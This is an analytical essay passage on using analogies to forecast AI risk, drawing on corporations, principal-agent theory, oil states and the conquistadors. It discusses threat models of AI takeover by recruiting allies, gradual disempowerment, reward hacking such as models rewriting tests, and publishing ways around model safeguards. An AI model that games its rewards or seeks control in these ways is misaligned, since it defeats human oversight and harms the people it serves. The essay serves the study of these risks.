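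Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses corporations to challenge the standard argument for an AI catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout the argument. In this version, corporations pursue goals because that is profitable. Nobody knows how to give them goals that fully match human welfare, and a company that only maximises revenue may do well for years before it blatantly harms society. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual, so they should gradually gather power and take control of the future. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much, since hardly anyone expects corporations to end humanity.

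Grace's point is mainly about logic. Someone may answer that corporations are safe because they depend on people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace accepts that this could be true, but says the argument about AI must then include the missing condition and show that AI meets it. This demand is fair, but her point is weaker as evidence that AI will be safe, partly because nobody could have written her essay if corporations had killed everyone. The record of smaller disasters is a better guide because people survive those and can count them.

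That record looks worse if it includes states. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues, in reply to Grace, that the most powerful AI systems should be compared with the most powerful organisations, and that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have brought disaster on millions of people. The essay also suggests that companies might have behaved as badly if governments hadn't stopped them from acquiring such power.

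The East India Company gives some support to that suggestion. By the early nineteenth century this British trading firm had an army of about 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. Parliament ended its rule only in 1858, about a century after its first major conquest. Modern companies operate under states that can fine them, break them up or imprison their directors. Their good record therefore shows how powerful agents behave under a stronger supervisor, which a very capable AI might not have.

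Barnett and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from Microsoft. Nobody could simply switch Microsoft off, but it couldn't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, where people can notice and correct faults. Whether people can do this depends on how long AI systems stay in that range and whether their faults are visible then.

### Speed, copying and human staff

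In *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, distinguishes a system's throughput, the amount of work it completes in a given time, from its latency, the delay before it responds. A disk sent by post can carry more data per hour than a slow internet connection, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Companies similarly get through enormous amounts of work, but they can't react faster than the people who make their decisions, and usually react more slowly. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control them. An AI could have high throughput and also react within milliseconds.

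Companies are also less intelligent than their size suggests. Miles imagines that the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that a team always picks its best idea. With those numbers, the best of 100 ideas averages about 150 and the best of 1,000 about 165. (Miles gives about 125 and 135, which would fit a standard deviation about half as large.) Even with eight billion people, the best idea would average only about 228. A real company does worse, because its staff tend to make the same mistakes and its managers may not recognise the best idea. In 2016, for example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that expert commentators first took for a mistake, and a company of Go experts would probably have rejected it.

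Companies also have to recruit and train their staff one by one, whereas the computers that trained an AI model can then run many copies of it. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ a second. If one running copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same computers could in principle run about 116,000 copies. Memory limits would reduce the number, but the developer could still acquire the equivalent of a large company's workforce overnight.

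Companies also need people to carry out their plans. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a forum discussion of Grace's essay, notes that employees can refuse to do something objectionable, and that large conspiracies tend to leak. Copies of an AI might keep a secret much better. List, writing about responsibility, similarly notes that a company can't act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system can potentially operate with little or no human input.

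Together, these differences answer Grace's demand well, because they identify conditions that corporations don't meet and AI might. AI doesn't yet meet them all, since it still depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Grace also argues that AI systems might not gather power as companies do, because they will probably not earn wages and the proceeds of their work would go to their owners.

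The differences also weaken Cotra's side of the comparison. A single neural network has no boardroom, shareholders or voting rules, so if it drifts from its makers' purposes, the cause must be something else. Economists have studied one cause that could apply to both companies and neural networks.

### Paying for what can be measured

In a principal–agent problem, a principal gives a task to an agent whose interests differ and whose work the principal can't fully observe. A homeowner who hires a builder can see whether a wall is straight, but not what is inside it. Even a detailed contract can't cover everything that might happen. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that developers face a similar problem when they specify what an AI should do, and that they could learn from how lawyers and economists handle gaps in contracts.

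In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what happens when an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one. A teacher, for example, may be responsible for both test scores and curiosity. Let *t₁* be the effort spent on the measured task and *t₂* the effort spent on the other. Suppose the agent is happy to do 10 units of work in total and finds any departure from that unpleasant, at a cost of

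*½(t₁ + t₂ − 10)²*.

An agent on a fixed salary does 10 units of work and doesn't mind how they are divided between the two tasks, so the principal can ask for five units of each. If the work is worth *t₁ × t₂*, because each task is useless without the other, its value is 25.

Now suppose the principal adds a bonus of 2 for each unit of *t₁*. The agent can earn 2 by moving a unit of effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one, without working more in total, so *t₂* falls to zero. The agent then increases *t₁* until the marginal cost of effort, *t₁* − 10, equals the bonus, at *t₁* = 12. The agent is working 20% harder, but the work is worth 12 × 0 = 0.

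Holmström and Milgrom proved that in cases like this it is best to pay no bonus. The result depends on the two tasks competing for the agent's effort. If better teaching improved both test scores and curiosity, a bonus for scores could help both.

Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer reported much the same pattern in 2010, from a trial in Kenyan schools that gave teachers prizes based on their pupils' exam results. Scores on those exams rose, and teachers held more exam preparation sessions. But the teachers didn't come to school more often or set more homework, and the gains faded after the programme ended.

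Reward in AI training plays the part of the bonus. If developers reward a model for passing software tests, and can't measure whether its code does what the user needs, the two-task result predicts that training will favour passing the tests wherever the two compete. Models that rewrite tests fit this prediction. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect more systematically in 2022. They let one network stand in for human judgment, trained a second to imitate its ratings, and then selected a language model's answers by the second network's scores. At first the answers also got better by the standard of the first network, but with stronger selection they got worse. Their quality followed roughly

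*quality = d(α − βd)*,

where *d* measures how far selection had moved the model from its starting point, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at *d = α/(2β)* and is back where it started at twice that distance. Moderate pressure on an imperfect measure therefore helped, and heavy pressure undid the gain.

The problem is worse for AI in one respect, because training changes a system's dispositions, while a bonus changes only what employees do. If the bonus ends, a teacher can go back to teaching what it didn't reward, but an AI system may keep the habits that its reward produced. Developers can retrain it, but they first have to notice what it has neglected. The two-task model is limited as evidence for catastrophe, because it predicts that agents will neglect whatever nobody measures, not that they will seize power.

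### What economists' models leave out

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether neglect would lead to catastrophe. In 2019 Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable proxies for what people want, and some of them come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear doesn't fit the large economic literature on agents who fail their principals.

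Economists measure such failures partly by agency rents, the gains an agent keeps beyond the minimum needed to get the job done. Hanson read Christiano as predicting that these rents would become so large that people would be worse off than without AI. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the literature and consulted several economists to see whether it supports him.

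They concluded that it says little either way. Christiano told them that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AI systems would gradually accumulate and later use to gain influence, perhaps by violence. If an employee saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, economists wouldn't count the employer's loss as an agency rent, because their models cover how much the agent gets, not what the agent does with it afterwards.

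The principal–agent literature is even less informative about the accidents that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. The danger arises because nobody knew the machine could do this. Almost all principal–agent models exclude such accidents because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Economists could drop that assumption, but they would then have to decide which harmful actions the AI could take, and that choice would determine the model's result.

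Carlier and Davidson's review found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a customer who signs a contract with a cleverer firm. Small changes to the models' assumptions can also change their results completely. One reader pointed out that the review doesn't explain how the search was done, which matters because its main findings are that certain kinds of papers don't seem to exist.

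#### Who would enforce the contract?

Most of these models also assume that a court will enforce whatever the two sides agree to. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, made this his main objection to Hanson. He argued that agents behave because somebody can punish them, and that people can't count on being able to punish powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson think the assumption is reasonable while AI is about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI does the enforcing. They add that people would quickly stop using AI that broke its agreements. A commenter doubted this, which seems justified, since people would first have to find out about the breach, and a company might keep using the AI if its rivals did.

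Another commenter thought the objection was too literal, because developers shape an AI's motives rather than sign contracts with it, and if they succeed, the AI won't want to break the agreement. That is true, but it replaces the question of enforcement with the question of whether training gives AI the intended motives, which economists can't answer.

#### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in the comments that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano. He had said that people who think AI will differ radically from ordinary agents should have to argue for that view. He also pointed out that real employers often don't know what their employees can do. If this caused a large share of real failures, economists would have had good reason to model it.

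He has a point about the burden of argument, and ordinary delegation works well enough that people keep doing it. But this experience mostly comes from principals and agents who have similar abilities and are both subject to courts. It gives little guidance about cases where neither condition holds.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the principal-agent framework to language-model agents that hide their goals from people or from other agents. It argues that recent terms for such scheming, such as "covert subversion", describe things economists had already defined. Shared definitions would make it easier to borrow results from economics. It is still unclear whether those results carry over, because, as Carlier and Davidson noted, few models have an agent that is cleverer than the principal.

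### States that don't need their citizens

The need for human staff helps keep companies under control. States similarly depend on workers to tax, officials to administer the law and soldiers to fight. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed.

Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this dependence without any AI seizing power. Companies would replace workers because AI is cheaper, and governments would replace officials and soldiers for similar reasons. Each step might look sensible. But economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve people less as that need disappears. The changes could also reinforce each other, because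 people who lose income also lose political influence, which makes it harder to protect the income they have left.

The closest existing cases are states that depend on revenue from oil or minerals. A government that can fund itself by selling oil has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to bargain with them. Political scientists have tested this idea for decades, with mixed results.

#### Oil and democracy

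In 2001, Michael Ross reported that among 113 states between 1971 and 1997, those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments used oil revenue to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. But some of these countries may have been undemocratic before anyone found oil there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by following individual countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. In 2011, they reported that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources.

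Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined those data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until many governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. This fits the proposed mechanism well, because oil money could free rulers from depending on their citizens only once the rulers received it. But Ross found this explanation after seeing the data, so it deserves less confidence than a successful prediction.

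#### Oil and prosperity

The claim that resources make countries poorer has held up less well. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found in 1995 that economies with large resource exports had grown more slowly since about 1970. They measured those exports as a share of the whole economy, which can mislead. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, and one has an economy of $20 billion and the other of $200 billion, the shares are 50% and 5%. Oil may appear to have made the first country poorer, but the country may depend on oil because the rest of its economy had already failed. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte used estimates of the resources in the ground instead, and in 2008 they found no evidence that resources slowed growth. When Tomas Havranek and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of resources and growth in 2016, about 40% of the results showed a negative effect, 40% no effect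 and 20% a positive effect.

Comparisons within one country come closer to isolating the mechanism that matters for AI, because the laws and the electoral system stay the same. In 2013, Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels reported that Brazilian municipalities that received oil money spent much more on services, but that residents' living conditions improved very little. In a 2017 study, Lucie Gadenne found that Brazilian municipalities improved their schools when they collected more tax, but not when they received more money from the central government. This is fairly good evidence that governments use money better when it comes from the people they serve.

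#### From oil to AI

Oil and AI would affect a government's motives differently. Suppose a schools programme costs a government 100 and raises people's taxable income by 400. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets 120 back, so even a selfish government would pay for the schools. Oil revenue doesn't change this calculation. But if AI does so much of the work that schooling adds only half as much to incomes, the government gets 60 back, and a selfish government would close the schools. AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil-rich ruler still has to keep loyal. In these respects, the evidence from oil may understate the danger from AI.

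In other respects, the comparison with oil states may overstate the risk. Many of them had weak institutions when the oil money arrived, whereas much of the income from AI would go to countries that are already democracies. Norway struck oil in 1969, has remained democratic, and has put most of the government's oil income into a public fund. The fund is good evidence that voters can keep control of income they don't earn. But Norwegians were still working, paying taxes and serving in the army when they set it up, so we can't tell from Norway whether voters could secure the same arrangement after their government had stopped needing them.

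## How to choose and combine several analogies

Matthew Barnett complained in 2024 that people often choose an analogy about AI because it evokes the picture they want, then treat that picture as an argument. For example, someone who wants to warn people about AI can point to oil states whose rulers stopped needing their citizens, while someone who wants to reassure them can point to Norway, which is also rich in oil.

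One of Barnett's examples is a comparison Cotra relayed in her 80,000 Hours interview between AI and a baby chimpanzee raised in a human home. The chimpanzee may be charming, but it remains alien to its owners and could tear their faces off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been just as valid. The two animals differ partly because people domesticated dogs but not chimpanzees, so anyone who picks one of them has already assumed an answer to the disputed question of whether AI training resembles domestication or the rearing of a wild animal.

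Barnett distinguishes three uses of an analogy. It can explain a new idea, put a picture in someone's mind, or supply an example from a reference class, which is a set of past cases comparable to a new one. How often an outcome occurred in those cases helps people estimate how likely it is in the new one. The chimpanzee analogy explains well how an AI could seem friendly and still be dangerous, but it doesn't show how likely this is. If people want to use an analogy to support a probability, Barnett wants them to search for every relevant case, including those that count against the analogy. He would prefer them to rely mostly on detailed arguments about AI itself.

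### Hidden analogies and opposing pairs

Several readers of Barnett's essay doubted that anyone can forecast AI without analogies. In the essay, Barnett wrote that he expects people to deliberately shape AIs to fill human roles, and that he expects the AIs to join society, work alongside people and befriend many of them. One reader objected that this makes AIs sound like children, so their presence everywhere seems reassuring before anyone has argued that they are safe. The reader added that the same description would be alarming if it began by calling AIs alien minds. Barnett replied that he had meant the passage as a picture, not an argument.

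That defence of the passage is fair, but the objection applies to forecasts in general. Barnett called his expectations a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which also compares future systems with present ones. If a forecaster states the comparison, other people can at least see what to criticize.

The comparison that seems most natural may also be the most misleading. One commenter argued that comparing AI to aliens is unlikely to produce a precise but false model, because nobody knows what aliens would do. People who compare future AI to today's language models can easily become overconfident. Cotra made this kind of mistake when she used progress on an old image classifier to predict progress on much harder tasks.

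Another reader suggested offering analogies in opposing pairs. A writer who favours one analogy would also give a plausible alternative, then explain why the first is better or where AI lies between the two. This makes it harder to choose analogies one-sidedly, but only if the alternative is serious. In the interview, Cotra and her host contrasted the chimpanzee analogy with a comparison to a tool, Google Maps. Cotra rejected the tool comparison because programmers don't write an AI's behaviour line by line. Barnett thought it was too easy to reject, since few well-informed optimists now think of AI that way.

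### How many analogies there are to choose from

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…* (2023) and sorted them into five groups. The table gives one example from each.

| What the analogy describes | Example | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A brain | Ideas from neuroscience |
| How AI works | An evolutionary process | Unexpected solutions and reward hacking |
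| How people relate to AI | An animal | Legal responsibility, and whether AI deserves protection |
| What people use AI for | A weapon | The laws of war and the spread of AI to other states |
| What side effects AI has | A pollutant | Energy use and the quality of online information |

With so many analogies to choose from, finding one that fits a conclusion proves little. Suppose each of the 55 has a 5% chance of seeming to support a particular false claim, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁵, or about 94%. An analogy that someone searched for to support a claim is therefore much weaker evidence than one that people had to consider anyway.

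The choice of analogy can have practical effects. Maas describes lawsuits in which artists called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Critics replied that the generators are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A court that accepts the first comparison is more likely to find copyright infringement. But a metaphor doesn't always decide what people think. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, a majority of people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher law enforcement, and so did a smaller majority of those who read about it as a "virus".

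An analogy used for prediction can be wrong, because it relies on a shared mechanism that may be absent. Maas argues that a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and this may be true for a lawmaker who has to decide which agency should regulate AI. Many of Maas's 55 metaphors can't serve as evidence at all. For example, nobody has observed an alien or a demon, so neither can be a source system.

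### Three conquests as precedents for a takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, used history to answer people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three small forces that defeated much larger opponents within a few years:

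- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec emperor hostage. By 1521 he had conquered the capital, Tenochtitlan, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. He captured the emperor in an ambush and ruled through him.
- Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

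Kokotajlo attributes the success of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso to somewhat better technology and more experience of encounters with unfamiliar societies, which made them better at strategy and diplomacy. None of them had weapons that were impossible to defend against, and Afonso's opponents sometimes had more cannon than he did.

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk Kokotajlo gave a few months later, described conquest as persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once. Cortés made his final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. The corresponding danger from AI is that some people might defeat others with the help of AI advisers, which then become the real rulers.

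Kokotajlo's model describes the shared mechanism better than the image of 500 men beating an empire, and it answers one common criticism. A Times Higher Education review of *Empires of the Weak*, J. C. Sharman's book on European expansion, stresses that Cortés succeeded only with the help of thousands of allied fighters and imported diseases, but the model already includes the allies.

Disease is a more serious problem for the precedent. Several readers, including Barnett, argued that smallpox had wrecked the American empires. Kokotajlo first added a caveat about times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. He pointed out that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that an epidemic can't explain victory against such odds unless it removes almost all of a society's strength. Suppose an empire is 10,000 times as strong as the invaders. If it loses 90% of its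 people and 90% of its strength, it is still 1,000 times as strong. But if the deaths also destroy its chain of command and its strength falls by 99.9%, it is only ten times as strong. A future AI might not arrive during an epidemic, so the value of the precedent depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

#### Which failures belong in the reference class?

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only convenient cases. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes. He also found Afonso after predicting from the other two that similar stories must exist. That successful prediction is some evidence for his argument, but he was searching for another success, so the search wouldn't have turned up failures. Even Afonso failed to take Aden, the port near the entrance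 to the Red Sea, in 1513.

When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Macmillan's *The Search for Other Mexicos*, a chapter of an American history textbook, lists six failed Spanish expeditions between 1521 and 1542. Calusa warriors killed Juan Ponce de León in Florida. Sickness and local attacks destroyed Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón's settlement in Georgia. Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition ended in a shipwreck. Hernando de Soto and Juan Rodríguez Cabrillo died during their expeditions, and Francisco Vásquez de Coronado gave up after two years.

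At least two reference classes are defensible. One is every Spanish expedition that set out to find riches on the American mainland. Cortés and Pizarro succeeded and these six failed, so the base rate of success is 2 in 8, or 25%. Another includes only the expeditions that reached a large empire, which gives a base rate of 2 in 2, or 100%.

Two cases are too few to justify certainty. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, treats every possible success rate as equally likely beforehand. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, it gives the next attempt a probability of

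*(s + 1)/(n + 2)*.

The wide class then gives 3/10 = 30%, and the narrow one gives 3/4 = 75%. The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent, but Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

The textbook's list is incomplete, but adding cases changes the result less than changing the definition does. In *Los conquistadores*, Restall and Fernández-Armesto (2013) describe Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada, who set out into what is now Colombia in 1536 with about 800 Spaniards. Only 197 survived the journey, but over two years among the Muisca they played rival chiefs off against each other and collected a fortune in gold and emeralds. His second large expedition, from 1569 to 1572, was a disaster. Counting both expeditions raises the wide base rate to 3 in 10. *The Western Invasion* adds Tristán de Luna's failed colony in Florida and three more failures there between 1560 and 1563, which lowers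 the rate to 3 in 14, or 21%. The narrow base rate doesn't change, because none of these expeditions met an empire.

The records also make the force look smaller than it was. Restall and Fernández-Armesto explain that conquistadors wrote to the king to ask for rewards, so they exaggerated their own deeds and hardly mentioned the African and indigenous fighters with them. Historians who rely on these letters face a problem similar to publication bias in animal research.

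De Soto's expedition is the most informative of the failures. He had grown rich in Peru, and he spent his fortune on what History News Network calls the largest and best-equipped army yet raised for the New World. According to Macmillan, he had more than 600 men, more than Cortés or Pizarro started with. His failure suggests that technology and experience were not enough, and that success also depended on the society under attack. The Aztecs and Incas had an emperor to capture and a system of tribute to take over, whereas the Maya of Yucatán had many independent rulers, and the Spanish needed about twenty years and several campaigns to conquer most of the peninsula.

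The right reference class therefore depends on the claim. An AI that sought power would start in a world full of wealth and institutions, so an expedition that failed because it found no empire is hardly relevant. Expeditions that local people fought off are relevant on any definition. If we add only Ponce de León and Ayllón to the narrow class, the base rate is 2 in 4. Applying any of these rates to AI would also require an argument that modern power is concentrated enough to capture. A few companies run much of the world's computing, but many states control the armies.

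A low success rate per attempt can still be alarming if there are many attempts. If four independent attempts each have a 25% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Kokotajlo's conclusion doesn't need a base rate. He argued only that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than some people think, and a few successes are enough to show that a conqueror needn't start out stronger than everyone else.

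Using more reference classes doesn't remove the problem of choosing them. One forecaster collected dozens of reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI, including species that died out after people arrived, dangerous inventions and product recalls. The starting probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the forecaster weighted and interpreted these classes.

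### The arithmetic of several analogies

How much support a second analogy adds depends on whether it relies on the same mechanism as the first. The formula from the discussion of laboratory black holes makes this precise. It gives the credence in the claim as *x + (1 − x)h*, where *x* is the credence in the shared mechanism and *h* is the credence in the claim without that mechanism.

Suppose the claim is that AI agents will cause a serious disaster that nobody intended, with the same illustrative numbers as before, *h* = 0.2 and *x* = 0.3. The stock market crash of May 2010 supports the claim because feedback between programs contributed to it. That analogy alone gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

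Someone might add the two Amazon sellers whose programs drove up the price of a textbook. This is also feedback between programs, so both analogies apply if and only if such feedback operates among AI agents. Since there is still only one uncertain mechanism, adding the second case doesn't in itself change the credence of 0.44. It can raise the credence slightly by showing that the feedback is more common than the first case suggested. If it raises *x* to 0.32, the credence becomes 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.2 ≈ 0.46.

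The Kenyan teachers who received prizes for exam results provide a different mechanism, in which rewards for measured work lead people to neglect the rest. AI agents could cause a disaster through such neglect even if no feedback arose between them. The calculation needs three assumptions:

- Learning that one mechanism operates wouldn't change the credence in the other.
- Either mechanism alone would make the claim true.
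- If both mechanisms are absent, the claim still has a credence of 0.2.

If *x* is 0.3 for each mechanism, both are absent with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so at least one operates with a probability of 0.51. The credence in the claim is then

*0.51 + 0.49 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61*.

Most real pairs fall between these two cases. Suppose learning that the feedback operates would raise the credence in the neglect from 0.3 to 0.6, perhaps because both depend on developers failing to test agents properly. The probability that both mechanisms operate is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the probability that at least one operates is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.42. The result is 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.2 ≈ 0.54.

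#### When two analogies disagree

Aviation is evidence for the opposite conclusion, since public accidents led passengers and regulators to insist on safety. Suppose this mechanism would prevent an AI disaster if it operated, and we also give it a credence of 0.3. This mechanism and the feedback mechanism can't both hold in the strong sense the formula requires, because the claim would then be both true and false.

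We can start by treating the two mechanisms as independent, then rule out the impossible combination. Only the supporting mechanism operates with a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and only the opposing one with the same probability. Neither operates with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The remaining 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 belongs to the impossible case. Without it, the probabilities add up to 0.91, so we divide each by 0.91 and get about 0.231, 0.231 and 0.538. The credence in the claim is

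*0.231 × 1 + 0.231 × 0 + 0.538 × 0.2 ≈ 0.34*.

This correction doesn't apply if someone already allowed for the conflict when choosing the two values of 0.3. The two values then leave 0.4 for the case in which neither mechanism operates, and the result is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38.

The opposing analogy lowers the credence from 0.44 to 0.34, which is still above the original 0.2. Two equally credible analogies on opposite sides move the estimate towards one half instead of cancelling out, because each is equally likely to be the one that decides the matter. If *h* had been 0.8, the same pair would have lowered the credence to about 0.66.

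#### Long lists

Mistakes about whether analogies are independent matter more as the list of analogies grows. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller pairs thirteen ways in which superintelligent AI could go wrong with historical precedents. Suppose we assign a credence of 0.1 to each precedent's mechanism operating, and any one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the thirteen are independent, the probability that at least one operates is 1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.75, and a credence in catastrophe that started at 0.2 rises to about 0.80.

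But if all thirteen depend on a single assumption, for example that people couldn't correct the AI in time, then either all of them apply or none do, and the credence rises only to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. A reader who counts precedents without checking what they have in common can't tell which of these results is more accurate. A list of dangers also leaves out the opposing cases, which would lower either number.

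### A procedure for using analogies

Maas recommends asking which features of AI a metaphor highlights, which it hides and what other metaphors were available. Those questions help people notice a one-sided choice, but they don't show whether a prediction is true. The following steps add a test:

1. State the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. "AI is like a conquistador" is too vague, but "an AI with a small lead over its rivals could gain control of a country by recruiting allies" is not.
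2. Name the mechanism that produced the outcome in the source system, and give a reason to expect it in AI.
3. List the disanalogies, and ask of each one whether it would stop the mechanism. Froude's wax hulls differed from real ships in a way that made no difference, while friction made a large difference that he could calculate.
4. Look for source systems that point the other way, and for failures as well as successes. Do this before estimating any probability, because it is harder to choose a reference class fairly after seeing what it implies.
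5. Derive a prediction about existing AI that would probably fail if the mechanism were absent.
6. Test the prediction, then revise *x* or the claim itself.

For example, researchers often find ways around an AI model's safeguards and must decide whether to publish them. Suppose the claim is that publishing one makes AI harder to misuse within a year. The source system is software security, where, as Maas notes, disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders. The mechanism is that the maker learns of the flaw, or comes under pressure to fix it, and users install the fix before many attackers can exploit the flaw.

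One disanalogy is that a software repair can remove the faulty code, while training a model to resist one trick may leave it open to a reworded version. Another is that some misuse, such as more convincing fraud, exploits people, and a software update cannot make them less vulnerable. Research on dangerous viruses offers a reason not to publish. In 2011 and 2012, scientists argued over whether to publish experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Critics feared that somebody could copy the method long before most people had a vaccine.

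If the comparison with software is right, models that developers update after publication should resist reworded versions of the trick as well as the original. Researchers can test this now by trying both on versions of the same model from before and after the update. They should also test tricks that people reported only to the developer, because otherwise they can't separate the effect of publishing a trick from the effect of telling the developer about it. If publication makes no difference, or the updated models resist only the original wording, *x* should fall.

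The comparison with software is much weaker for models with published parameters, because a company can update a model that runs on its own computers but can't repair copies that other people have downloaded.
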